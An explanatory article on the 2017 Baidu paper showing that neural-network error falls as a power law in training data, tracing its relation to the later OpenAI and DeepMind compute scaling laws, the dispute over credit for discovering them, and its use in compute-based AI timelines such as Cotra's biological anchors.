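# The 2017 Baidu scaling paper and its use in AI forecasting

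## What the Baidu team measured in 2017

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness, Narang and seven colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, came out in December 2017. The team trained neural networks on increasing amounts of data in four fields: machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, the networks' error fell along a regular curve as the data grew. The paper appeared about two years before the better-known formulas that relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. Historians of the field now cite it as a starting point for research on scaling, and forecasters cite it as evidence about how AI improves.

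### Data, parameters, loss and power laws

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples (the training data) through the network in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the answers. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) explains that larger datasets generally require more parameters because there is more detail to capture. More data and more parameters both increase the number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers call the total training compute and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations).

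To test a trained network, researchers run it on examples held back from training and compute its loss (or error), which is lower when the predictions are better. For a speech recogniser, the loss can be the share of characters it gets wrong. Researchers usually score a language model, which predicts the next word or character of a text, by its cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A loss of 3.37 is about as good as narrowing each word down to 29 equally likely candidates.

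In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For example, if loss follows a power law in the amount of data, and ten times the data cuts the loss by a fifth, then the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by a fifth. A power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The slope of the line is the exponent, and a separate constant sets its height.

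### The authors

Several of the authors specialized in computer hardware and systems. Joel Hestness has a doctorate in computer architecture and had researched the design of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train most neural networks), according to a conference biography from O'Reilly. Greg Diamos led computer systems research at Baidu's Silicon Valley lab and had contributed to NVIDIA's Volta chip, according to O'Reilly's description of him for another event in 2018.

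Sharan Narang, the second author, was a systems researcher who worked on faster training and inference (running a finished model), according to The Next Platform's *A Deep Learning Performance Lens for Low Precision Inference*. He and Diamos presented the hardware benchmark DeepBench on Baidu Research's site. At Google, Narang co-led the open-sourcing of the code behind *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). He was also lead author of *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which found that many proposed changes to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reproduced that conclusion on models more than five times as large. By 2023 Narang was at Meta, and *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal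 and colleagues, 2023) listed him under technical and management leadership.

### How the measurement worked

The team wanted a learning curve for each field, meaning a plot of loss against the amount of training data. (The same phrase often refers to a plot of loss against training time, which is a different thing.)

The Baidu team began with a network design that had recently given the best published results on a large dataset, and reproduced those results. Then they shuffled the dataset, so that any part of it would resemble the whole, and split it into shards of roughly doubling size (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every model on a single validation set that didn't overlap with any of the shards.

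The most computationally demanding part was finding the right model for each amount of training data. A network with few parameters stops improving with more data once it reaches its capacity. In the speech experiments, a model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. If the team had trained one fixed network on every shard, the curve would have reflected that network's limits as much as the value of the data. So on the smallest shard they tried many combinations of layer count and layer width and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For each larger shard, they estimated how much bigger the model should be, trained several candidates around that size, often varying the learning rate and batch size too, and again kept the best. They also removed most of the usual regularisation (techniques that restrain a network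 from memorising its training data), because it would have made it harder to tell how large a model each shard needed.

Each point on the final curve is the best of many training runs. The study took roughly 50 years of GPU time, and the longest runs took six weeks.

The team had about 4.5 million German-English sentence pairs for translation and 11,940 hours of recordings for speech. The word-based language models trained on up to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset, and the character-based ones on up to 4%. The image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using between one and 800 pictures per category. None of these datasets is large by later standards. Our World in Data puts the training text of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 9.75 trillion words, more than twenty thousand times as much as Baidu's largest word models trained on.

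### The exponents

Two formulas summarise the results. In the first, $D$ is the number of training examples and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of the best model found at that size:

$$\varepsilon(D) = \alpha D^{\beta_g}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the height of the line and $\beta_g$, which is negative, its slope. The second formula gives the number of parameters in that best model:

$$\text{model size} \propto D^{\beta_p}$$

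The team found that $\beta_p$ was below 1 in every case, so the best model grows more slowly than the data. It was about 0.69 for most of the word models, which makes the best model nearly five times as large when the data grow tenfold. It was 0.573 for image classifiers. For the character models, it was 0.78 or 0.92, depending on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training).

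The table gives the measured values of $\beta_g$. The last two columns are calculated from these exponents, assuming that the power law continues to hold.

| Field | Loss | $\beta_g$ | Cut in loss from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Share of wrong tokens (word pieces) | −0.128 | 8.5% | about 225 times |
| Word language models | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 4.5% | about 36,000 times |
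| Character language models | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 6.3% | about 1,600 times |
| Image classification | Share of wrong labels | −0.309 | 19% | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | about 10 times |

Doubling the data multiplies the loss by $2^{\beta_g}$. For speech that is $2^{-0.299} \approx 0.81$, a cut of about 19%, and for word models it is $2^{-0.066} \approx 0.955$, a cut of about 4.5%. Halving the loss requires $2^{1/|\beta_g|}$ times as much data, which is about 10 times as much for speech and about 36,000 times as much for word models.

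The word model could never halve its loss, however much data it was trained on. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, a 2019 follow-up by Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, put the loss of the best word models at 3.37 and set a target of 2.48, close to estimates of the inherent unpredictability of English text. Half of 3.37 is below 1.7, and more data cannot take a model below the irreducible error. The 36,000-fold figure therefore only describes how flat the line is.

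The table is not a reliable ranking of how hard the fields are, because its rows use different kinds of loss. On the same ImageNet models, the team got an exponent of −0.309 when only the network's first guess counted, −0.350 for cross-entropy, and −0.488 when any of the network's five best guesses could count as right. Halving the loss therefore requires about nine times as much data by the first measure and about four times as much by the last.

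Earlier theory had also predicted power laws, but much steeper ones, usually with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. An appendix to the Baidu paper shows how −0.5 arises when someone estimates a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it and counting. The expected error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tosses, so four times as many tosses halve the error. In most fields, the networks' error fell much more slowly as data increased. Baidu's announcement, which ETF Trends republished, said that real models learn from real data more slowly than theory suggests, and the paper described the measured exponents as unexplained.

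*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a candidate explanation for language. Words far apart in a text have only weak statistical links, whose strength falls with distance $n$ roughly as $n^{-b}$. A model can use a link only if it stands out from the random noise in the training text, and that noise shrinks as $D^{-1/2}$, as with the coin. The usable distance therefore grows as $D^{1/(2b)}$. If the remaining uncertainty about the next word falls with usable context as $n^{-\gamma}$, then the loss above its floor falls as $D^{-\gamma/(2b)}$. Both $b$ and $\gamma$ are properties of the text, and the prediction matched the curves of Transformers trained on two modest collections, one of short stories and one of Wikipedia articles. The derivation does not cover images or speech. For data in general, the *Scaling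 laws literature review* on the forum LessWrong favored a family of theories in which the exponent shrinks as the number of dimensions along which the data really vary increases.

### A lower curve with the same slope

According to the second half of the announcement on ETF Trends, the researchers were most surprised that different network designs in the same field gave the same exponent. A better design moved the whole line down without making it steeper.

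If that is right, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the data by a constant. For example, the team trained its character models with two optimisers, standard gradient descent and a newer method called Adam. The exponents were nearly equal (−0.0936 and −0.0954), and Adam's curve lay about 5% lower. With an exponent near −0.094, lowering the loss by 5% would otherwise take about 1.7 times the data, whatever the size of the dataset. A steeper line would help far more, because its advantage would grow with the data.

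The evidence for this claim is thin, though. The team compared architectures in only two of the four fields. For word models, they compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs, then the standard network for text, with a recurrent highway network, which has a different internal structure. For speech, they compared Baidu's own Deep Speech 2 with a model that had an attention mechanism. All of these are recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. The image classifiers varied in depth and width but were all ResNets, and translation had a single design. The team did not test the Transformer, which had appeared earlier in 2017. Going from two layers to four also made the word models about 1.5% worse, so not every comparison tested an improved design.

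The reported exponents are also slightly inconsistent. In the text, Hestness and colleagues give the word models a common exponent of −0.0656, to within 1%. In their appendix, the LSTM has −0.066 and the recurrent highway network −0.070, a difference of about 6%. Over the 400-fold range of data they measured, this would separate the curves by only two or three per cent, which is hard to see on a plot. The difference grows when the curves are extrapolated. Halving the loss takes about 36,000 times the data with an exponent of −0.066, but about 20,000 times with −0.070.

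The team stated this claim with varying confidence. They wrote in the abstract that better models "do not appear to affect" the exponent, in the conclusion that better models do not affect it, and in the discussion that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent". The last wording fits the evidence best. Later tests of the claim matter to forecasters, who need to know whether new algorithms change the exponent.

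### Where the straight line starts and stops

A power law cannot describe the whole learning curve, and the authors sketched one with three regions.

With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. Below roughly 25 pictures per category, the ImageNet models' error was close to the 99.9% expected from picking among 1,000 labels at random, and additional pictures hardly helped. Past that point the power-law region begins, and each further example helps the network with cases it has not seen. Eventually the curve flattens at the irreducible error, which comes from unpredictability in the data and from flaws such as mislabelled examples.

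The team measured only the first two regions on real tasks. They never reached the flat part in any of the four fields, but they included it in the sketch because they had confirmed on toy problems that it exists. Forecasters therefore lack one of the most useful numbers, since they can't tell from a straight line where it will end. The team suggested using human performance as a rough guide. If people given the same information make fewer mistakes than the model, there is probably still room to improve.

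Even within the power-law region, the fit was imperfect. Models trained on the larger shards tended to do worse than the fitted line predicted. The word models began to drift from the line at 10% of the Billion Word Dataset and the character models at 2%, and the translation models and Deep Speech 2 drifted too. The team attributed this to the difficulty of training large networks and to models running out of capacity. Their tuning results gave this explanation some support. Raising the batch size and learning rate of the large language models usually closed much of the gap, and the tuned word models ended up on the line or slightly above it. In several fields, the team also ran out of GPU memory before they could train the largest models on the largest datasets.

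The Baidu team tuned a model further when its result fell above the line, but not when it fell on the line. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, and the team recommended it, advising engineers to treat a departure from the power law as a sign that something is wrong with the model or its training. That is probably good engineering advice, but the practice also means that the line's straightness at its upper end, the end that matters for extrapolation, is partly due to the team's expectation that it would be straight.

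### What the authors said one could predict

The Baidu team had practical uses in mind. If designs in a field share a slope, researchers can compare them on small datasets and scale up only the best one, because its lead should persist. This depends on the slope being fixed and on the small dataset being large enough to have left the guessing region, and the team admitted it had no method for checking the second condition. A company can also estimate how much a larger dataset would improve a model before paying for it.

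Their strongest statements about prediction concern the resources needed to reach a target accuracy. The first formula gives the amount of data, the second gives the size of the model, and the two together allow an estimate of the compute. Baidu patented the idea. Patent Leaderboard lists a US patent from February 2023 titled "Predicting deep learning scaling", with Hestness and Narang among the inventors.

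Hestness and two of the co-authors did this calculation in their 2019 follow-up. For word models to go from a loss of 3.37 to the target of 2.48, the data must grow by a factor of $(3.37/2.48)^{1/0.066}$, or about 100, to 77 billion words. The model must grow about 23 times, to 23.8 billion parameters, and one pass through the data would take a single chip of the time about 84 years. For character models they projected 971 times the data and 456 times the parameters. These figures are probably too low. The language targets lie close to the estimated floor, and the calculation assumes that the straight line continues all the way to them, but according to the authors' own sketch the curve should flatten before then. The numbers are uncertain in other ways too. For speech, the exponent and targets printed in the follow-up give a factor of about 20, but its table lists 33.

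The Baidu team also expected each new generation of chips to bring a predictable gain in accuracy, because faster chips can train larger models on more data in the same time. The gain should be bigger in some fields than in others, and chip designers could use the exponents to decide which applications to build for. The team applied the same reasoning to techniques that trade some accuracy for speed, such as arithmetic with fewer digits. Using the time saved to train a larger model on more data may recover the lost accuracy.

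All of this connects compute to accuracy only through the data. Hestness and colleagues did not plot loss against training compute or fit a law to it; that step came later. They aimed to lower error rates on tasks such as transcribing speech and labelling photographs, and did not forecast a date for advanced AI or discuss general intelligence.

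## From data curves to compute laws, and who gets the credit

The Baidu curves relate loss to the amount of training data, but a company planning a large training run is limited by compute, meaning how many chips it can use and for how many months. Converting data into compute requires an estimate of how much arithmetic each training example requires. Joel Hestness and two of his Baidu coauthors made that estimate in their 2019 follow-up, which projected what five applications would need to reach ambitious accuracy targets.

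Hestness and colleagues counted the operations in real training runs. Above roughly 30 to 100 million parameters, the compute needed per training example rose in proportion to the number of parameters. One pass through the data therefore takes compute proportional to $N \times D$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of examples. The last column of this table multiplies their projected growth in data by their projected growth in model size.

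| Field | Loss, then and at target | Data | Parameters | Implied compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word language models | 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word | 100 times | 23 times | 2,300 times |
| Character language models | 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character | 971 times | 456 times | 440,000 times |
| Translation | 28% to 12% of word pieces wrong | 750 times | 90 times | 68,000 times |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% to 4% of characters wrong | 33 times | 6.6 times | 220 times |
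| Image classification | 19.4% to 5% of labels wrong | 81 times | 12 times | 970 times |

Speech and images looked manageable, at about three months per pass through the training data on a single chip. Translation would take about 44 years and the character models about 9,600. The team advised chip designers to add much more memory for the recurrent networks then used for language. That advice soon became outdated because language models moved to the Transformer, but the compute needed to train a Transformer is also roughly proportional to $N \times D$.

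### Data and model size in one formula

Baidu's curves give the loss of the best model for each amount of data. They don't give the loss of a particular network on a particular dataset, which is what an engineer usually wants to know. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, supplied a formula for that. They used six image datasets and three text datasets, and trained networks of several sizes on several fractions of each one. With the data fixed, a larger network lowered the error until it levelled off at a height that depended on the data. With the network fixed, more data lowered the error until it levelled off at a height that depended on the network. The simplest formula with both properties is

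$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible error, the second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. When one of those two terms is much larger than the other, shrinking the smaller one barely helps. (The full version has an adjustment for the region in which networks only guess.)

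The team tested the formula by fitting it to networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and then predicting the errors at larger scales. These predictions had an average relative error of less than 5% on ImageNet and on a collection of Wikipedia text.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also kept every training setting fixed as they scaled up, partly to avoid the temptation to tune. Their result therefore doesn't depend on the selective retuning that helped straighten Baidu's curves, although they used smaller datasets than Baidu did.

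### OpenAI adds compute

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured compute directly in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities when the other two were not limiting it, with an exponent of −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute.

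They estimate training compute by counting operations. For each token, a Transformer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a single pass through $D$ tokens with $N$ parameters takes $C \approx 6ND$ operations.

Like the Baidu team, Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a network mattered little. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, which Baidu had used, did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

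Baidu's word models imply a compute law of the same form. Assume one pass over the data, so that $C \propto ND$, and insert Baidu's finding that the best model grows as $N \propto D^{0.69}$:

$$C \propto D^{1.69}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.59}, \qquad \text{loss} \propto D^{-0.0656} \propto C^{-0.039}$$

Ten times the compute would then cut the loss by about 9%, compared with about 11% under OpenAI's exponent of −0.050. This calculation is an illustration, and Baidu published no such law. The exponent would stay the same if training used a fixed number of passes through the data, but would change if the number of passes varied with the size of the dataset.

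The same arithmetic gives −0.053 for Baidu's character models with standard gradient descent and −0.050 with Adam. The Adam figure matches OpenAI's, but this is weak confirmation because OpenAI's models were a different kind of network, were trained on different text, and predicted word pieces instead of characters. Baidu's word figure also differs from its character figures by about as much as it differs from OpenAI's. Still, anyone who had done this calculation in December 2017 would have had a roughly correct slope two years before OpenAI published its own.

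### How much data should a larger model get?

In their review of earlier research, Kaplan and colleagues called the two Baidu papers "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature", but they disagreed with Baidu about how dataset size ($D$) scales with model size ($N$). Baidu's $N \propto D^{0.69}$ is equivalent to $D \propto N^{1.45}$, so a model ten times as large corresponds to 28 times as much data. OpenAI's comparable figure was $D \propto N^{0.74}$, or 5.5 times as much.

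The two teams asked different questions, though. The Baidu team started with a dataset and looked for the model that fitted it best. Without much regularisation, a network that is too large does worse on new examples, so there is a best size. The OpenAI team kept some regularisation and stopped training once the loss on held-out text stopped improving. In their formula, a larger model is never worse on the same data. Data must grow as $N^{0.74}$, where $N$ is model size, to keep the penalty for scarce data small.

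Neither relation accounts for compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, and the compute-optimal model is the one with the lowest loss under that constraint. Kaplan and colleagues found that its size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and its training data only as $C^{0.27}$, which implies $D \propto N^{0.37}$. Larger models learned more from each token, so it was more efficient to train a very large one and stop while its loss was still about 10% above its final value. They estimated that this took 65% less compute than training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss.

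Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The OpenAI paper already contained a sign of trouble. If data grow only as $C^{0.27}$, the data law allows loss to fall no faster than about $C^{-0.03}$, but the compute law has it falling as $C^{-0.05}$, so at some point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The team estimated that this would happen at roughly $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher, in 2021, used $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is within the estimate's margin of error.

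### DeepMind corrects the split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question at DeepMind with more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Model size and data both grew as $C^{0.50}$.
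- They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes within each. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a clear minimum between. The exponents were 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data.
- They fitted a formula with the same three terms as the one from 2019. The exponents were 0.46 and 0.54.

All three say that data should grow about as fast as the model. The formula also shows how a compute law follows from separate laws for size and data. Minimising $L(N, D)$ while holding $C = 6ND$ fixed gives $N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The two reducible terms then shrink at the same rate:

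$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

This exponent applies to the loss above the floor $E$, so it is not directly comparable to −0.050 or −0.039, which describe the whole loss.

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and did better on a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. Developers often train small models on far more data than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

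| Research | What the team optimised | Data grow as | Data for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 | Model size for a given dataset | $N^{1.45}$ | 28 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Enough data to avoid overfitting | $N^{0.74}$ | 5.5 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Loss for a given amount of compute | $N^{0.37}$ | 2.3 times |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Loss for a given amount of compute | about $N^{1}$ | about 10 times |

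Baidu's exponent is closer to DeepMind's than OpenAI's compute-optimal exponent is. But Baidu did not anticipate Chinchilla, because Baidu's relation for choosing models does not account for the compute needed to train them.

Researchers still disagree about why OpenAI's split was off. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the loss drops as they do. The OpenAI team trained most models on one schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, and treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. Those losses were too high because the learning rate had not yet come down. The OpenAI team had tried other schedules and found that they made little difference, but they reported this for models trained to convergence, and they recommended stopping well before that. Hoffmann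 and colleagues also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the best model size does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows.

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) examined the usual explanation among later researchers, that the teams counted parameters differently. OpenAI left out the embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary and each position in the text. These make up most of a small model's parameters. They are about 94% of the total in a network with two layers and width 128, at the small end of OpenAI's range, but less than 3% in one of the largest, with 207 layers and width 768. Leaving them out therefore makes model size seem to grow much faster than it does. From the smaller network to the larger, OpenAI's count grows by a factor of about 3,700, while the full count grows by a factor of little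 more than 200.

In 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on large models at OpenAI, argued that a bug had made the original law wrong, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese news article *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. DeepMind's fit had a separate error. Besiroglu and colleagues questioned the confidence intervals of the fitted formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, and Wallstreetcn traces the problem to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. DeepMind's other two methods did not use that procedure, so the equal split does not depend on it.

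### Who discovered scaling laws?

Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote in the January 2023 *Scaling laws literature review* that the modern study of scaling laws "arguably started" with the Baidu paper. Hoffmann and colleagues credited the OpenAI team with first showing a predictable relation between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. Both statements can be true, because Baidu measured how loss falls with data, while OpenAI measured how it falls with parameters and compute. Baidu's second formula does involve parameters, but it gives the best model size for a dataset and doesn't predict the loss at other sizes, so crediting Baidu with laws in all three quantities overstates its work.

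Villalobos left out research from before 2015, which made a 2017 starting point more likely, though he acknowledged that the subject was much older. Some of the theory that predicted steeper curves than Baidu found dates from the early 1990s, when Shun-ichi Amari and others, whom Hestness and colleagues cited, applied statistical mechanics to simple networks. In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs proposed training classifiers on small samples, fitting a power law that levels off, and extrapolating it to decide which classifier to train on the full dataset. One of the uses that Baidu recommended 24 years later is very similar.

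In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using growing portions of a billion-word corpus. The Baidu team thought the errors appeared to follow a power law. They also estimated that the size of some of Banko and Brill's models grew as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.72, close to the 0.69 of Baidu's own word models. Rosenfeld and colleagues listed later studies, from 2015 onwards, that found power laws in the amount of data.

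Hestness and colleagues at Baidu wrote that, as far as they knew, they were the first to measure how both error and model size scale across a broad range of fields and models. This is a narrower claim than having discovered scaling laws, and it holds up well against the older research above, which was either theoretical or dealt with narrower sets of problems. The breadth matters for forecasting because a regularity that appears in four fields is less likely to be a peculiarity of one dataset.

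In late 2024 and early 2025, people argued over whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws before OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined Baidu in late 2014 and was later the last-listed author of the OpenAI paper, which credits him with guidance throughout the project. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he recalled noticing at Baidu that speech recognition models kept improving as the team added data, made them larger and trained them for longer. He said he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and at first suspected the pattern might be peculiar to speech.

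The paper on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser, came out in 2016, with Amodei among its authors. According to Hestness and colleagues, it showed that word errors fell as a power law as the data grew, for a single model of 68 million parameters. Baidu had therefore published a data curve for speech before the 2017 paper extended the method to other fields.

Amodei also said in the interview that the OpenAI paper of early 2020 "first showed it for language". This is reasonable for parameters and compute but wrong for data, since Baidu had published curves for word and character language models in 2017.

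The argument about credit has continued. Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* (roughly, "Baidu's fiercest former employee"), a Chinese business article, appeared the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026. It describes the speech results as an early form of scaling laws, and reports that Gregory Diamos, who later co-wrote the 2017 paper, had come across Amodei's code at Stanford and pressed Baidu to hire him.

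These recollections support the view that, well before 2017, people in Baidu's lab expected scale to help. They are much weaker evidence that the 2017 paper led to OpenAI's laws. Amodei said that he became convinced between 2014 and 2017, and mentioned early results from OpenAI's first GPT model. He named Ilya Sutskever, Rich Sutton and the essayist Gwern as others who had reached similar views, but did not mention Hestness. The OpenAI team cited the Baidu paper, so they knew of it, but the citation doesn't show that they got the idea from it.

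## How compute-based timelines use the result

Compute-based timelines turn a learning curve into a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. To make one, a forecaster has to choose a level of performance that counts as advanced AI, estimate how much compute is needed to reach it, and estimate how fast developers' compute is growing.

The forecast date depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. The 2019 follow-up by Hestness and colleagues implied that word models would need about 2,300 times as much compute to reach their target loss, which is a little over 11 doublings. If training compute doubles every 3.4 months, that takes just over three years. If it doubles every ten months, it takes more than nine years, and if it doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, it takes about 22 years.

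In *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), which was discussed on the forum LessWrong, Joe Carlsmith looked back on how slowly he had come to feel worried about AI. He remarked that scaling laws had existed "back in 2017, or at least 2020", and that some people he knew had noticed and bet on them. The earlier date presumably refers to the Baidu paper.

A reader replied that the public evidence at the time was consistent with long timelines. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people extrapolated from this that a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. They concluded that the trend had to stop by then, and that unless general AI arrived first, an "AI winter" of low investment would follow. The reader added that OpenAI's growth rate was probably wrong, and that compute had been doubling every six to ten months.

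If compute doubles every 3.4 months from 2018 to 2025, it grows by a factor of about 27 million. If it doubles every six months, the factor is about 16,000, and if every ten months, about 340. The Baidu paper gave a reason to think that more data and larger models would keep helping, but it did not show how long companies could afford them, so a person could have accepted everything in it and still expected progress to stall.

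### Compute as a proxy for progress

The slower growth rates match those in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems released since 1952. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, and about every six months for most systems after that. The compute used for a separate group of very large models, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, started 100 to 1,000 times higher and doubled about every ten months.

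OpenAI's 3.4-month figure came from only 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues think it was too fast because the analysis treated two separate trends as one, which made the jump to very large models look like faster growth. Their own figure for the largest models is also uncertain. It comes from 16 systems and has a 95% range of about 8 to 17 months. The team chose those systems by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold.

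The Baidu paper is one of six works they cite in their introduction as evidence of the relationship between AI capabilities and scale. From that relationship, they infer that compute can serve as a measurable proxy for progress. None of the paper's numbers enter the calculations, so the growth rates would be the same without the citation.

The paper partly supports using compute as a proxy for AI progress. Baidu showed that error falls predictably as data grow, and the paper's second formula implies that the compute needed grows predictably too. Compute is therefore a reasonable proxy for lower error with a given method. It is a poorer proxy for overall progress because researchers also find better methods, and Sevilla and colleagues themselves name algorithms as one of three factors that drive the field.

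### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential compute-based timeline is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, though Cotra warned that it didn't represent his views.

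Cotra considered six hypotheses about how much training compute such a model would need. One started from the computation done by evolution, another from a human lifetime, and another from the size of the genome. She put the most weight on three versions of a hypothesis in which the model does about as much computation per second as a human brain. For these she used the formula

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

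$F$ is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time a person would experience as one second. $H$ is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must run before feedback shows whether it did well. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of such horizons needed in training, which serves as the amount of data. Cotra's central estimates were $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$.

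For a model on the scale of the brain, she took $F = 10^{16}$ and $P = 3 \times 10^{14}$. The model then needs about $1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{14}$ horizons. If each horizon lasts one second, training takes about $6.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, about 20 million times as much as GPT-3 took. If each lasts a year, training takes about $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP.

Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model with $3 \times 10^{9}$ parameters, between a bee and a mouse in size, and got $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $200 million. The printed formula mistakenly has $10^{11}$ in place of the number of parameters, which would give about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but the stated answer matches the $3 \times 10^{9}$ she assumed.

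Scaling research informs Cotra's forecast through $\alpha$, which sets how fast data must grow with model size. Cotra's value of 0.8 is close to the 0.74 that OpenAI found for avoiding overfitting, and far from the 1.45 obtained by inverting Baidu's relation for word models. The Baidu paper may have contributed to the idea that such a relation exists, but it did not supply Cotra's value.

### The correction to the data exponent

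DeepMind found in 2022 that data should grow in proportion to model size, which meant that $\alpha$ should be about 1. In a comment on an Alignment Forum post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton wrote that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, they will therefore need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated. He wrote that this delays the forecast by a few years for anyone who relies on the brain-based hypotheses.

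The calculation multiplies the growth in model size by the growth in data. The table repeats it with Baidu's inverted exponent.

| Data grow as | Data for a model 100,000 times larger | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| $N^{0.8}$ (Cotra) | $10^4$ times | $10^9$ times |
| $N^{1}$ (DeepMind) | $10^5$ times | $10^{10}$ times |
| $N^{1.45}$ (Baidu's word models, inverted) | $1.8 \times 10^7$ times | $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ times |

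The last row is not a fair forecast, because inverting Baidu's relation gives the dataset size for which a model of a given size would be the best choice, and that can be far more data than the model needs to be worth training. The answer also varies widely by field. Inverting the exponents for Baidu's other models gives compute multiples from about $3 \times 10^{10}$, for character models trained with Adam, to about $5 \times 10^{13}$, for image classifiers.

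Hilton's factor of ten was an illustration. Cotra's central estimate is a model only about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, so correcting the exponent from 0.8 to 1 raises the compute by a factor of $1{,}700^{0.2}$, or about 4.4. The horizon $H$, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty, has a much larger effect. Changing it from a second to a year multiplies the compute by 30 million.

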